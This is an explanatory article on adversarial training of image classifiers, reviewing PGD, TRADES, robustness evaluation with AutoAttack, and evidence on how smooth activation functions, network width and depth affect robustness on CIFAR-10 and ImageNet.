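# Activation functions, width and depth in adversarially trained networks

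## What is adversarial training, and what do activation, width and depth mean in it?

Adversarial training is a way to train neural networks, most often image classifiers, to withstand small input changes that an attacker has chosen to cause a mistake. Ordinary classifiers usually fail under such changes, even when a person cannot see them. Adversarial training generates these changes throughout training and fits the network to the altered images. The network can be any ordinary one, and its designer still has to choose an activation function (the nonlinear function applied to each layer's weighted sums), a width (the number of channels, or feature maps, each layer computes) and a depth (the number of layers). Much of the evidence on these choices comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and from ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand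 classes.

### The objective and its two steps

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with weights θ on an image x, y for the correct label, and L for the loss, a number that rises as the network gives the correct label less probability. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

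min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

Here E is the average over images and δ is the perturbation, with one number for each colour value of each pixel. ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute value among those numbers, so the attacker may alter every pixel as long as no colour value changes by more than the perturbation limit ε. The usual limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in a standard image file, and 4/255 on ImageNet.

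The inner maximization is an attack on the network as it currently stands. Nobody can solve it exactly for a network of useful size, so trainers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The search starts from a random δ within the limit and repeats one update:

δ ← clip to [−ε, ε] of ( δ + α · sign( ∇δ L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ) )

The gradient ∇δ L gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient, moves every value by the same step α, and clips any change that exceeds the limit. With k repetitions, the procedure is called PGD-k. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, used ten steps of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. These steps add up to 20/255, which is more than the full width of the range permitted for each pixel value.

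Mądry and colleagues tested whether an approximate maximum is good enough by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different perturbations, but the losses there were nearly equal, with no outliers. The team conjectured that a network trained against PGD would resist any attack that relies on gradients. The conjecture has held up fairly well, since a stronger set of attacks later lowered the measured robustness of their CIFAR-10 network only from 47.0% to 44.0%.

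The outer minimization is then ordinary training on x + δ. The trainer treats δ as a constant, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed image, and updates the weights. The attack has to start again on the next batch because the weights have changed. Each attack step adds one forward and one backward pass, so training with PGD-10 needs eleven backward passes per batch, compared with one for ordinary training.

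### TRADES

The formula above never presents the network with an unperturbed image. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proposed an objective that does. They start from an identity: a network's error rate under attack is its error rate on clean images plus the share of images that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of a decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each part:

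L( f(x), y ) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The first term rewards the right answer on the clean image. The second penalizes any change in the predicted probabilities when the image is perturbed. It does not use the label, so a network that gives the same wrong probabilities before and after the attack incurs no penalty from this term.

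The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. On CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer network and a 20-step PGD attack, a weight of 0.1 gave 91.3% accuracy on clean images and 26.5% under attack. A weight of 1 gave 87.0% and 44.7%, and a weight of 5 gave 81.7% and 50.6%. The first increase raised accuracy under attack by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4, while the second raised accuracy under attack by only 6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5. When architectures are compared, one network can therefore look more robust than another merely because it was trained with a larger β.

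Zhang and colleagues also give a toy case in which the conflict is unavoidable. The inputs lie on a line, and the correct label alternates every ε. A perfect classifier makes no errors on clean inputs but fails on every input under attack, because a boundary is always within the attack's reach. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. Real images are not arranged like this, so the example proves only that a trade-off can exist.

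### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation, and it can never exceed clean accuracy because leaving the image unchanged is also permitted. Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020, *RobustBench*), so researchers run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. Although a successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, a failed one may have missed a perturbation that works. Every figure published this way is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and how close it is depends on the attack.

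An attack can fail because the gradients it follows are poor, even though the network is no more robust than before. This is called gradient masking. Croce and Hein (2020) show in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that rescaling a network's output scores can cause it. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant leaves the network's decisions unchanged but pushes its probability for the chosen class to almost 1. The gradient of the usual loss then shrinks towards zero, and at the limits of computer arithmetic it becomes zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow. One published CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 81.3% had 79.7% accuracy under a PGD variant that used this loss, but only 40.2% under a more varied set of attacks.

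The problem was once widespread. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven depended on it. They list some symptoms: a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, an attack without access to gradients beats one with access, or a much larger perturbation limit fails to produce many more mistakes. They did not believe that adversarial training with PGD had this problem, but Gowal and colleagues note that training with fewer than seven PGD steps often produces it unless the trainer takes special care. One of their large networks, trained with a variant of the adversarial loss, scored 71.1% against PGD-20 but only 60.6% against stronger attacks.

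Weak gradient attacks are a particular worry when comparing activation functions, because replacing the activation changes the gradients that the attack uses. A difference in measured robustness could then reflect how useful the gradients are to the attack rather than how robust the networks are.

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make such mistakes rarer. It runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the ordinary loss and the other a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. AutoAttack was tested on 49 published networks without random components. It gave a lower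 robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one of them, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13.

RobustBench is the public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues built on AutoAttack. It excludes networks whose input gradients are generally zero, networks with a random component, and networks that run an optimization loop for each prediction, because standard attacks do not measure their robustness reliably. The maintainers rerun the evaluation themselves, and if another attack gives a lower robust accuracy, they publish that too. Each entry names the architecture and says whether training used extra data. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 models on the main CIFAR-10 list, with a mean clean accuracy of 87.5% and a mean robust accuracy of 53.4%. On average, their clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks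 with the same or a closely related architecture.

### Activation functions and their slopes

Each layer of a network computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies the activation function to each sum. The long-standing default is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The table compares ReLU with four common alternatives. In the table, s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid, Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and φ is its density. The last two columns give each function's slope just to the left and just to the right of zero.

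| Function | Formula | First derivative | Slope at −0.01 | Slope at +0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 0 for x < 0, 1 for x > 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Softplus | log(1 + eˣ) | s(x) | 0.498 | 0.502 |
| SiLU (Swish) | x · s(x) | s(x) + x · s(x) · (1 − s(x)) | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| GELU | x · Φ(x) | Φ(x) + x · φ(x) | 0.492 | 0.508 |
| ELU | x for x ≥ 0, eˣ − 1 for x < 0 | 1 for x ≥ 0, eˣ for x < 0 | 0.990 | 1 |

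ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 as the input crosses zero. ReLU has no derivative at zero itself, so software assigns one by convention, though no choice of value removes the jump. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, found that this choice changed the computed gradients about half the time in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, although in theory it should hardly matter.

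The other four functions have a continuous first derivative, which is what "smooth" means in this literature. ELU is smooth only when the constant multiplying its negative branch is 1, because otherwise its slope jumps at zero. Softplus and SiLU also have versions with adjustable sharpness. Softplus becomes (1/α) · log(1 + e^(αx)), and at α = 10 its slope over the same small interval rises from 0.475 to 0.525. SiLU is the β = 1 case of Swish, x · s(βx), where β is unrelated to the β in TRADES. As α or β grows, the function approaches ReLU, so the bend can be adjusted continuously from gentle to almost a corner.

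Adversarial training uses these slopes twice, first to compute the gradient for the pixels, which it needs to find the perturbation, and then to compute the gradient for the weights, as in ordinary training. Backpropagation computes each gradient by multiplying the local slopes along each path through the network, and the activation's derivative is one of the factors at every layer. With ReLU, that derivative is either 0 or 1. As PGD moves the image, the sums entering some units cross zero, which switches the paths through those units fully on or off, so the gradient computed at one step may be a poor guide to the loss a short distance away. With a smooth function, the derivative changes gradually.

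Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, conjectured that the jump harms both steps, and reported that the choice of activation changes robustness substantially. The choice matters much less in ordinary training. Ramachandran, Zoph and Le (2017), in *Searching for Activation Functions*, trained the same wide network on CIFAR-10 with each function. Median accuracy over five runs was 95.3% for ReLU, 95.5% for both SiLU and GELU, 94.9% for Softplus and 94.1% for ELU. Smoothness alone was no advantage there, since Softplus and ELU are smooth but did worse than ReLU.

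### Width and depth in a Wide ResNet

Most CIFAR-10 experiments on robustness use the Wide ResNet, which *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) introduced for ordinary classification. The network is built from residual blocks. Each block has two convolutional layers with 3 × 3 filters and adds their output to the block's input. The blocks form three stages. The first works at the full 32 × 32 resolution, the second at 16 × 16 and the third at 8 × 8, and the number of channels doubles from each stage to the next.

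The name WRN-d-k gives the depth d and the widening factor k. The network has three stages of two-layer blocks, so adding one block to every stage adds six layers. Each stage therefore has (d − 4)/6 blocks, where the 4 accounts for the layers outside the blocks. The stages have 16k, 32k and 64k channels. For example, WRN-28-10 has four blocks per stage and 160, 320 and 640 channels. WRN-70-16, the largest network that Gowal and colleagues trained, has eleven blocks per stage and 256, 512 and 1,024 channels.

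A network's parameter count grows roughly linearly with depth and roughly with the square of the width factor k. A 3 × 3 convolution from a channels to b channels has 9ab weights. Adding a block adds a fixed number of such layers, while raising k increases both a and b. The sizes that Zagoruyko and Komodakis list follow this closely. At k = 10, going from 16 layers to 22 and then to 28 raises the count from 17.1 million to 26.8 million and then 36.5 million, an increase of 9.7 million each time. At 40 layers, doubling k from 4 to 8 raises it from 8.9 million to 35.7 million, a factor of four. Because later stages have more channels, a typical block in the third and last stage has sixteen times as many weights as one in the first, and about three quarters of all the weights are in that stage.

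Going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 multiplies the number of blocks by 11/4 = 2.75 and the parameters per block by (16/10)² = 2.56. Together these predict a 7.04-fold increase, to about 257 million parameters, but the actual figure is 267 million. The estimate is low because the first layer of each stage takes in fewer channels than the other layers and so has fewer parameters, which lowers the total proportionally more in a stage of four blocks than in one of eleven. Computation rises by a similar factor. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports 10.5 billion operations for a forward pass through the smaller network and 77.6 billion for the larger, and adversarial training repeats that pass for every attack step.

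This pair differs in both depth and width, so we can't tell which of them produced a gain from one network to the other. A cleaner comparison keeps the parameter count about the same and changes the shape. WRN-40-8 has 35.7 million parameters and WRN-28-10 has 36.5 million. In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, Zagoruyko and Komodakis measured a test error of 4.66% for WRN-40-8 and 4.17% for the shallower, wider WRN-28-10.

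## Why did replacing ReLU with a smooth activation help on ImageNet?

When Xie and colleagues replaced ReLU with SiLU in an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network with about 25 million parameters, its robust accuracy on ImageNet rose from 33.0% to 42.3%. Clean accuracy also rose, from 68.8% to 69.7%, and the swap added no parameters. They attributed the gain to better gradients, because a smooth function has no jump in slope.

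Xie and colleagues trained each network for 100 epochs (passes through the training images) on the ordinary ResNet schedule. They found each perturbation with a single PGD step as long as the perturbation limit, ε = 4/255. One gradient therefore determined the whole perturbation, and if it pointed the wrong way for some pixels, no later step could correct it. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes this training attack as a weak adversary. Robust accuracy for these networks means accuracy under a much stronger attack, PGD-200 with the same limit and steps of 1/255.

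### Changing only the backward pass

A SiLU network computes a different function of the image from a ReLU network, so comparing the two can't show that gradients are responsible for the improvement. Xie and colleagues therefore began by changing only the gradients and keeping the function the same.

Backpropagation is a separate calculation from the forward pass, so it can use a different function's slope. Xie and colleagues kept ReLU's output but replaced its slope with that of a sharpened Softplus, s(10z), where s is the sigmoid and z is the unit's weighted sum. A unit with z = −0.1 passes on 27% of the gradient instead of none, and a unit with z = 0.1 passes on 73% instead of all of it. By z = ±0.5, the two slopes differ by less than 0.01.

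The replacement can go into the search for the perturbation, into the weight update or into both:

| Slope used to find the perturbation | Slope used to update the weights | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Softplus | ReLU | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| ReLU | Softplus | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Softplus | Softplus | 68.9% | 36.9% |

In the second row, the weight updates still use ReLU's gradient, and only the attacker's search changes. Robust accuracy rose by 1.5 points and clean accuracy fell by 0.5, as one would expect from harder training examples. Xie and colleagues also checked directly that using Softplus's slopes makes the attack stronger. Against a ResNet-50 trained without adversarial examples, a one-step attack left 16.9% of images correctly classified when it used ReLU's slopes and 12.9% when it used Softplus's.

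In the third row, the attack is the original one and only the weight updates change. Robust accuracy rose by 2.8 points and clean accuracy by 0.6, and the training loss on perturbed images fell from 2.71 to 2.59. A stronger attack can't explain these results, because the attack method did not change. It is slightly odd that an inexact gradient trained the network better than the exact one. Away from zero, ReLU's gradient is the exact gradient of the network's loss, while the Softplus version is not the gradient of any loss the network computes. A plausible reason the inexact gradient worked better is that the exact gradient describes the loss at one point, but an update moves the weights some distance, and many units switch on or off along the way. A smoothed gradient may better predict the effect of the whole update.

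Making both replacements gained 3.9 points, slightly less than the 4.3-point sum of the separate gains. The two effects are therefore mostly distinct, and the weight updates account for the larger one. Differences of this size are unlikely to be due to chance. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) used a different one-step recipe to train a ReLU ResNet-50 on ImageNet three times, and the standard deviation of its accuracy under PGD-10 across the three runs was only 0.15 points.

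The experiment doesn't separate two properties of softplus, either of which could have produced the gains. Its slope is continuous, and it passes some gradient through units with negative inputs, where ReLU passes none.

### Replacing ReLU altogether

The backward-pass replacement recovered 3.9 of the 9.3 points that separate ReLU from SiLU. Using the sharpened Softplus in the forward pass as well added another 1.5 points, bringing robust accuracy to 38.4%. SiLU was still 3.9 points ahead, and smoothness can't account for that difference because both functions are smooth. They do bend at different rates. The slope of the sharpened Softplus rises from almost 0 to almost 1 between z = −0.5 and z = 0.5, while SiLU's slope makes the same rise between about −1.3 and 1.3. How sharply an activation bends is the subject of *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial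 Robustness* (2026).

SiLU, GELU, Softplus and ELU also share a second feature that ReLU lacks. They give a non-zero output when the input is negative, so a unit that ReLU would silence still carries some information. To find out whether this was the real cause, Xie and colleagues built a function they called SmoothReLU, which is zero for every negative input:

SmoothReLU(x) = 0 for x < 0, and x − (1/α) · log(αx + 1) for x ≥ 0

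For positive x, SmoothReLU's slope is αx / (1 + αx), which starts at 0 and climbs towards 1, so the slope doesn't jump at zero. Each layer learns its own α, and as α grows the function approaches ReLU. A ResNet-50 with SmoothReLU reached 40.3% robust accuracy and 69.4% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 7.3 points higher than with ReLU, nearly four fifths of SiLU's gain, even though SmoothReLU outputs zero for all negative inputs. This result also resolves most of the ambiguity in the backward-pass experiment, because SmoothReLU, like ReLU, passes no gradient to inactive units.

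Xie and colleagues had found that smoothness helped a great deal even without a response to negative inputs. Peng and colleagues in effect tested the reverse when they included PReLU among the activations they tried in their ResNet-50. PReLU multiplies negative inputs by a learned constant instead of setting them to zero, but it keeps a corner at zero unless that constant happens to be 1. Under PGD-10 at 4/255, PReLU scored 30.4% and ReLU 30.6%, while the smooth activations SiLU and GELU scored 34.1% and 33.1%. Responding to negative inputs therefore did not improve robustness in this test without smoothness.

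Peng and colleagues measured a gain of 3.5 points from SiLU, much smaller than the 9.3 points that Xie and colleagues measured. They used a fast training method that left even the ReLU network with a clean accuracy of only 56.1%, and they tested with a weaker attack. SiLU helped in both setups, but the gain of about nine points comes from only one of them.

Xie and colleagues' other control starts from ELU, which is smooth only when α, the constant multiplying its negative branch, is 1. At α = 2, its slope drops abruptly from 2 to 1 at zero. A variant called CELU uses α(e^(x/α) − 1) for negative inputs, so its slope approaches 1 from both sides of zero for any α. Both functions level off at −α for very negative inputs. If the abrupt change in slope causes the harm, raising α from 1 to 2 should hurt ELU and leave CELU largely unharmed.

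ELU and CELU are identical at α = 1, where robust accuracy was about 41%. As α grew, ELU's robust accuracy fell steadily to about 33% at α = 2, while CELU lost little and finished more than seven points ahead. At α = 2, ELU's slope jumps by exactly 1 at zero, as ReLU's does, and its robust accuracy was almost the same as ReLU's, but this match is weak evidence. Raising α also makes ELU's slope exceed 1 for inputs slightly below zero, which enlarges the gradients passing backward through those units. CELU avoids both the larger slopes and the corner, so its advantage may not come from smoothness alone.

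### Was the gain real or a failure of the attack?

All the robustness figures so far come from PGD, so the smooth networks could look more robust only because PGD works less well on them. The gradient-quality explanation implies that smooth networks should be easier for a gradient attack to search, but this needs to be tested.

Xie and colleagues checked their attack in two ways. When they raised the number of PGD iterations, accuracy fell and then levelled off, which suggests that the attack had converged. When they raised the perturbation limit, the attack succeeded on more and more images. These are sensible tests for two of the symptoms of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed, and they can detect when an attack has no useful gradient to follow. But neither would reveal whether an attack that converged had missed perturbations that a different loss function or kind of search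 would find.

AutoAttack figures came a year later. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, trained new ResNet-50s with ReLU and with GELU, using one-step PGD at 4/255 and 100 epochs, much as in the 2020 paper. Two of that paper's five authors, Cihang Xie and Alan Yuille, were on the team. Clean accuracy was 66.8% with ReLU and 67.4% with GELU. Robust accuracy depended on the attack:

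| Test attack | ReLU | GELU | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-5 | 38.70% | 44.01% | 5.31 |
| PGD-10 | 34.19% | 40.98% | 6.79 |
| PGD-50 | 32.47% | 40.28% | 7.81 |
| PGD-100 | 32.26% | 40.27% | 8.01 |
| AutoAttack | 26.41% | 35.51% | 9.10 |

The advantage of the smooth activation grew each time the attack got stronger. Switching from PGD-100 to AutoAttack lowered the ReLU network's accuracy by 5.9 points and the GELU network's by 4.8. If GELU had only made perturbations harder for PGD to find, AutoAttack should have found them and narrowed the gap. The first rows also fit the gradient-quality explanation. Going from 5 steps to 100 lowered the ReLU network's accuracy by 6.4 points and the GELU network's by only 3.7, as expected if an attack on a ReLU network needs more steps to find the same kind of perturbation.

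The table also shows that the convergence check is weak evidence for the absolute level of accuracy. The GELU network's accuracy changed by only 0.01 points between 50 and 100 steps, yet it was nearly five points lower under AutoAttack. So the comparison in the 2020 paper holds up, but figures such as SiLU's 42.3% are probably several points too high. If SiLU lost as much under AutoAttack as GELU did, its accuracy would be about 37.5%, but Bai and colleagues did not test SiLU.

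In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) independently ran AutoAttack on Bai and colleagues' GELU network, using the 5,000 ImageNet images that RobustBench selects, and also measured 35.5%.

Xie and colleagues revised their paper under a new title, *Revisiting Activation Function Design for Improving Adversarial Robustness at Scale* (2023). The abstract drops the name "smooth adversarial training" but keeps the argument that ReLU weakens adversarial training because it is not smooth. It gives the same ResNet-50 figures, 33.0% and 42.3%, and no AutoAttack result. The best evidence that the effect holds under AutoAttack therefore still comes from the retrained GELU network, not the better-known SiLU network.

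### Would a stronger training attack have done the same?

The training attack is the harder problem for the argument. A single-step attack relies on one gradient, so a bad gradient harms it most. With enough compute for several steps, the attack can recompute the gradient at each one. Keeping ReLU and using a better attack might therefore have produced some of the gain that came from SiLU.

Xie and colleagues trained the ReLU network with two PGD steps instead of one, which raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.1. Using Softplus's slopes in the attack had moved both accuracies in the same directions, but by more than twice as much. The second PGD step also increased the number of backward passes per batch from two to three. They also doubled the training to 200 epochs, in case ReLU only slowed the optimizer down. Clean accuracy rose by 2.6 points and robust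 accuracy fell by 1.8.

Longer training lowered the loss on perturbed training images from 2.71 to 2.62, nearly as far as using Softplus slopes in the weight updates had, but it reduced robustness instead of increasing it. Fitting the training images more closely is evidently not enough to improve robustness, so the Softplus slopes must do more than speed up the fit. Xie and colleagues did not establish what else the slopes do.

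Removing some of the ReLUs could conceivably help too, because a gradient would then pass through fewer corners. Peng and colleagues tested this for a different reason, which was to follow a newer network design that has fewer activations. Each block of a ResNet-50 contains three ReLUs, and with all three in place, accuracy under PGD-10 averaged 30.6%. It fell to 29.0% with two left in each block and 24.8% with one. Clean accuracy also fell in every case, so the network probably lost more from having fewer nonlinear steps than it could have gained from cleaner gradients. That makes the experiment a poor test of the gradient explanation, but it does rule out removing ReLUs as an easy fix.

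Results from other laboratories suggest that ReLU can do better than it did here. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained a ReLU ResNet-50 at the same limit with three attack steps, each two thirds of ε long. The rest of their recipe is close to that of Bai and colleagues. Both start with a learning rate of 0.1 and divide it by ten every 30 epochs, and the main difference is that Salman and colleagues stop at epoch 90 instead of 100. Their network has a clean accuracy of 63.86%. Peng and colleagues list a ReLU ResNet-50 with standard adversarial training and a clean accuracy of 63.87%, which is probably the same network or one trained with the same recipe. They report its robust accuracy as 38.96% under PGD-100 and 34.96% under AutoAttack.

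Bai and colleagues trained their networks against a one-step attack. Under AutoAttack, their ReLU network scored 26.4% and their GELU network 35.5%. A ReLU network that was probably trained against three steps scored 35.0%, half a point less than the GELU network. Singh and colleagues list a three-step ResNet-50 at 33.2%, and by that figure training against the stronger attack closes about three quarters of the 9.1-point gap. Most of the smooth activation's advantage in robustness could therefore be due to a badly trained ReLU baseline.

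These comparisons are between networks trained in different laboratories, so differences in training recipe may account for some of the effect. The last ten epochs are one possible cause, because extra training raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness in Xie and colleagues' own experiment, and the one-step ReLU network differs from the three-step ones in the same way. In their controlled comparison, adding a second step made almost no difference. If both results are right, the number of steps can explain the whole improvement only if a third step matters far more than the second. It is more likely that the number of steps and the rest of the recipe each explain part of the improvement, but these figures are not enough to work out how much.

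Extra attack steps in training add little robustness when the network is already smooth. Singh and colleagues varied the number of steps on a small ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design that uses GELU. Going from one step to two raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.4% to 47.5%. In a longer training run, a third step added 0.7 points, and on a larger version of the network it added 0.14. The gradient-quality account would predict these small gains, since an attacker with good gradients can achieve most of its effect in one step. The ConvNeXt also started from a fully trained ordinary classifier and used heavy image augmentation, so its results are not directly comparable with those of any ResNet-50 above.

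Even on the least favourable reading, the smooth activation has two advantages. One-step training needs two backward passes per batch and three-step training needs four, so the one-step GELU network reached slightly higher robustness than the three-step ReLU network with about half the computation. Its clean accuracy was also higher, by 1.6 points over the three-step network that Singh and colleagues tested and by 3.5 points over the one in Peng and colleagues' comparison. Adding attack steps made ReLU networks more robust but less accurate on clean images, whereas a smooth activation improved both kinds of accuracy.

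Training against a stronger attack can test this explanation of the backward-pass experiment. More PGD steps could supply the 1.5-point gain that came from a better attack, but not the 2.8-point gain from better weight updates, because the optimizer uses ReLU's slopes however carefully the attacker searches. If the explanation of the second gain is right, a smooth activation should keep a lead of a few points over ReLU even when both networks train against a strong attack. If the lead vanishes, the smooth activation's advantage depended mostly on training with a single attack step.

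## Does the gain from smooth activations hold on CIFAR-10 and with stronger training?

The gain is much smaller on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, and some smooth functions do worse than ReLU. Most CIFAR-10 experiments train against ten PGD steps instead of one. In those with reported figures, no smooth activation beats ReLU by more than about 1.5 points of robust accuracy, and many don't beat it.

Xie and colleagues (2020) found that not every smooth activation function helped on CIFAR-10. They trained an 18-layer ResNet against a one-step attack and tested it with AutoAttack. Softplus raised robust accuracy by 2.3 points and GELU by 0.7, with SmoothReLU between them. SiLU, the best function on ImageNet, did worse than ReLU, and so did ELU. Training error was also 4.1% higher than ReLU's with SiLU and 10.6% higher with ELU. This is hard to reconcile with the gradient-quality explanation, because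 smoother slopes in the weight updates had lowered the training loss on ImageNet. Xie and colleagues noted that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is very sensitive to its settings, and they left the search for better ones to future work.

Three other groups compared activation functions in networks trained against a ten-step attack. Gowal and colleagues tried six functions on WRN-28-10, with and without 500,000 extra images from a larger collection. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, tried eight on a ResNet-18 and then compared Softplus with ReLU on wider networks. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, suspected that earlier results depended on small networks and a single set of training settings, so they varied both. In the table, "standard" means the objective of Mądry and colleagues, and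 the last column gives the percentage-point change in robust accuracy when the named function replaces ReLU.

| Study | Data | Network | Objective | Training attack steps | Weight decay | Test attack | Change against ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Standard | 1 | Not stated | AutoAttack | Softplus +2.3, GELU +0.7, SiLU and ELU lower |
| Gowal and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | Standard | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | AutoAttack's two PGD attacks plus MultiTargeted | SiLU +0.60, Leaky ReLU +0.20, GELU −0.14, Softplus −0.19, ELU −1.60 |
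| Gowal and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and 500,000 extra images | WRN-28-10 | Standard | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | As above | SiLU +1.13, GELU +0.96, Leaky ReLU +0.14, Softplus −0.58, ELU −1.93 |
| Pang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Standard | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | PGD-10 | Softplus +0.72, Leaky ReLU −0.33, GELU −1.37 |
| Pang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Standard | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ (ReLU: 5 × 10⁻⁴) | PGD-10 | ELU −1.50, CELU −2.21, SELU −4.05, tanh −4.46 |
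| Pang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | TRADES | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | AutoAttack | Softplus +1.39 and +1.45 in two variants |
| Pang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | Standard | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | AutoAttack | Softplus +0.51 |
| Pang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-20 | Standard | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | AutoAttack | Softplus +0.38 |
| Pang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-10 | TRADES | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | AutoAttack | Softplus +0.08 |
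| Pang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-20 | TRADES | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | AutoAttack | Softplus −0.18 |
| Huang and colleagues, basic training | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | Residual networks of several sizes | TRADES | 10 (7 on Tiny-ImageNet) | Tuned for each function | From a suite that includes AutoAttack | SiLU, GELU, Softplus: no gain in most cases |
| Huang and colleagues, longer training with weight averaging | CIFAR-10 | Residual networks | TRADES | 10 | Not restated | From the same suite | Gain from smooth functions, clearest for SiLU |

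### Which differences are larger than noise?

Differences this small have to be compared with chance variation. Gowal and colleagues trained the ReLU network ten times, and the standard deviation of its robust accuracy was 0.23 points without the extra images and 0.25 with them. SiLU's gains are therefore about 2.6 and 4.5 standard deviations. (The paper's text puts the smaller gain at 0.8 points, but its table has 51.40% against 50.80%.) They also trained two networks for each setting and kept the one that did better on a validation set, which alone could add about 0.1 points to SiLU's gain over the ten-run ReLU average. SiLU's gain with the extra images is secure. Its gain without them is probably real but only about half a point.

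Leaky ReLU, which has a small fixed slope for negative inputs and keeps the corner at zero, changed robustness by no more than the noise in both settings. Softplus and ELU, which are smooth, reduced robustness. Gowal and colleagues concluded that smoothness does not reliably help on CIFAR-10 and that ReLU "remains a good choice".

With the extra images, the five activations ranked, from best to worst, SiLU, GELU, ReLU, Softplus and ELU. Ramachandran and colleagues found the same order for ordinary training on CIFAR-10, except that SiLU and GELU tied. A large part of the difference between these activations on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from how well they train in a wide residual network, rather than from any effect on robustness to attacks. But the gaps are wider under adversarial training. SiLU led ReLU by 1.1 points here, compared with 0.2 in ordinary training.

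### Do smaller networks gain more?

Pang and colleagues found that Softplus helped a ResNet-18 but did little for Wide ResNets more than four times its size, and they inferred that smoothness helps most when the network has too little capacity for adversarial training. The TRADES results show this best because they use AutoAttack at every size. Softplus raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.4 to 1.5 points on the ResNet-18, barely raised it on WRN-34-10, and lowered it slightly on WRN-34-20. The standard deviation over five TRADES runs of the ReLU WRN-34-10 was 0.10 points, so the gain on the ResNet-18 is much larger than the variation between runs if its runs vary by a similar amount. Softplus also raised clean accuracy by about a point on the ResNet-18 and lowered it by about a point on both wide networks.

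Results on ImageNet also fit this pattern. Xie and colleagues trained larger networks with ReLU and with SiLU, and the 9.3-point gain on a ResNet-50 fell to 6.6 points on a ResNet-152, which is three times as deep. It fell to 4.9 points on a much larger network that was deeper and wider and took higher-resolution images. WRN-34-10 uses 46 million parameters to sort tiny images into ten classes, nearly twice as many as a ResNet-50 uses to sort photographs into a thousand. The ResNet-50 is therefore much smaller relative to its task, which may be one reason smooth activations help so much more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

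Pang and colleagues did not test SiLU, though, so their evidence on network size comes from Softplus alone. In Gowal and colleagues' experiment, SiLU helped on WRN-28-10 while Softplus hurt, so capacity can't be the only factor in whether a smooth function helps.

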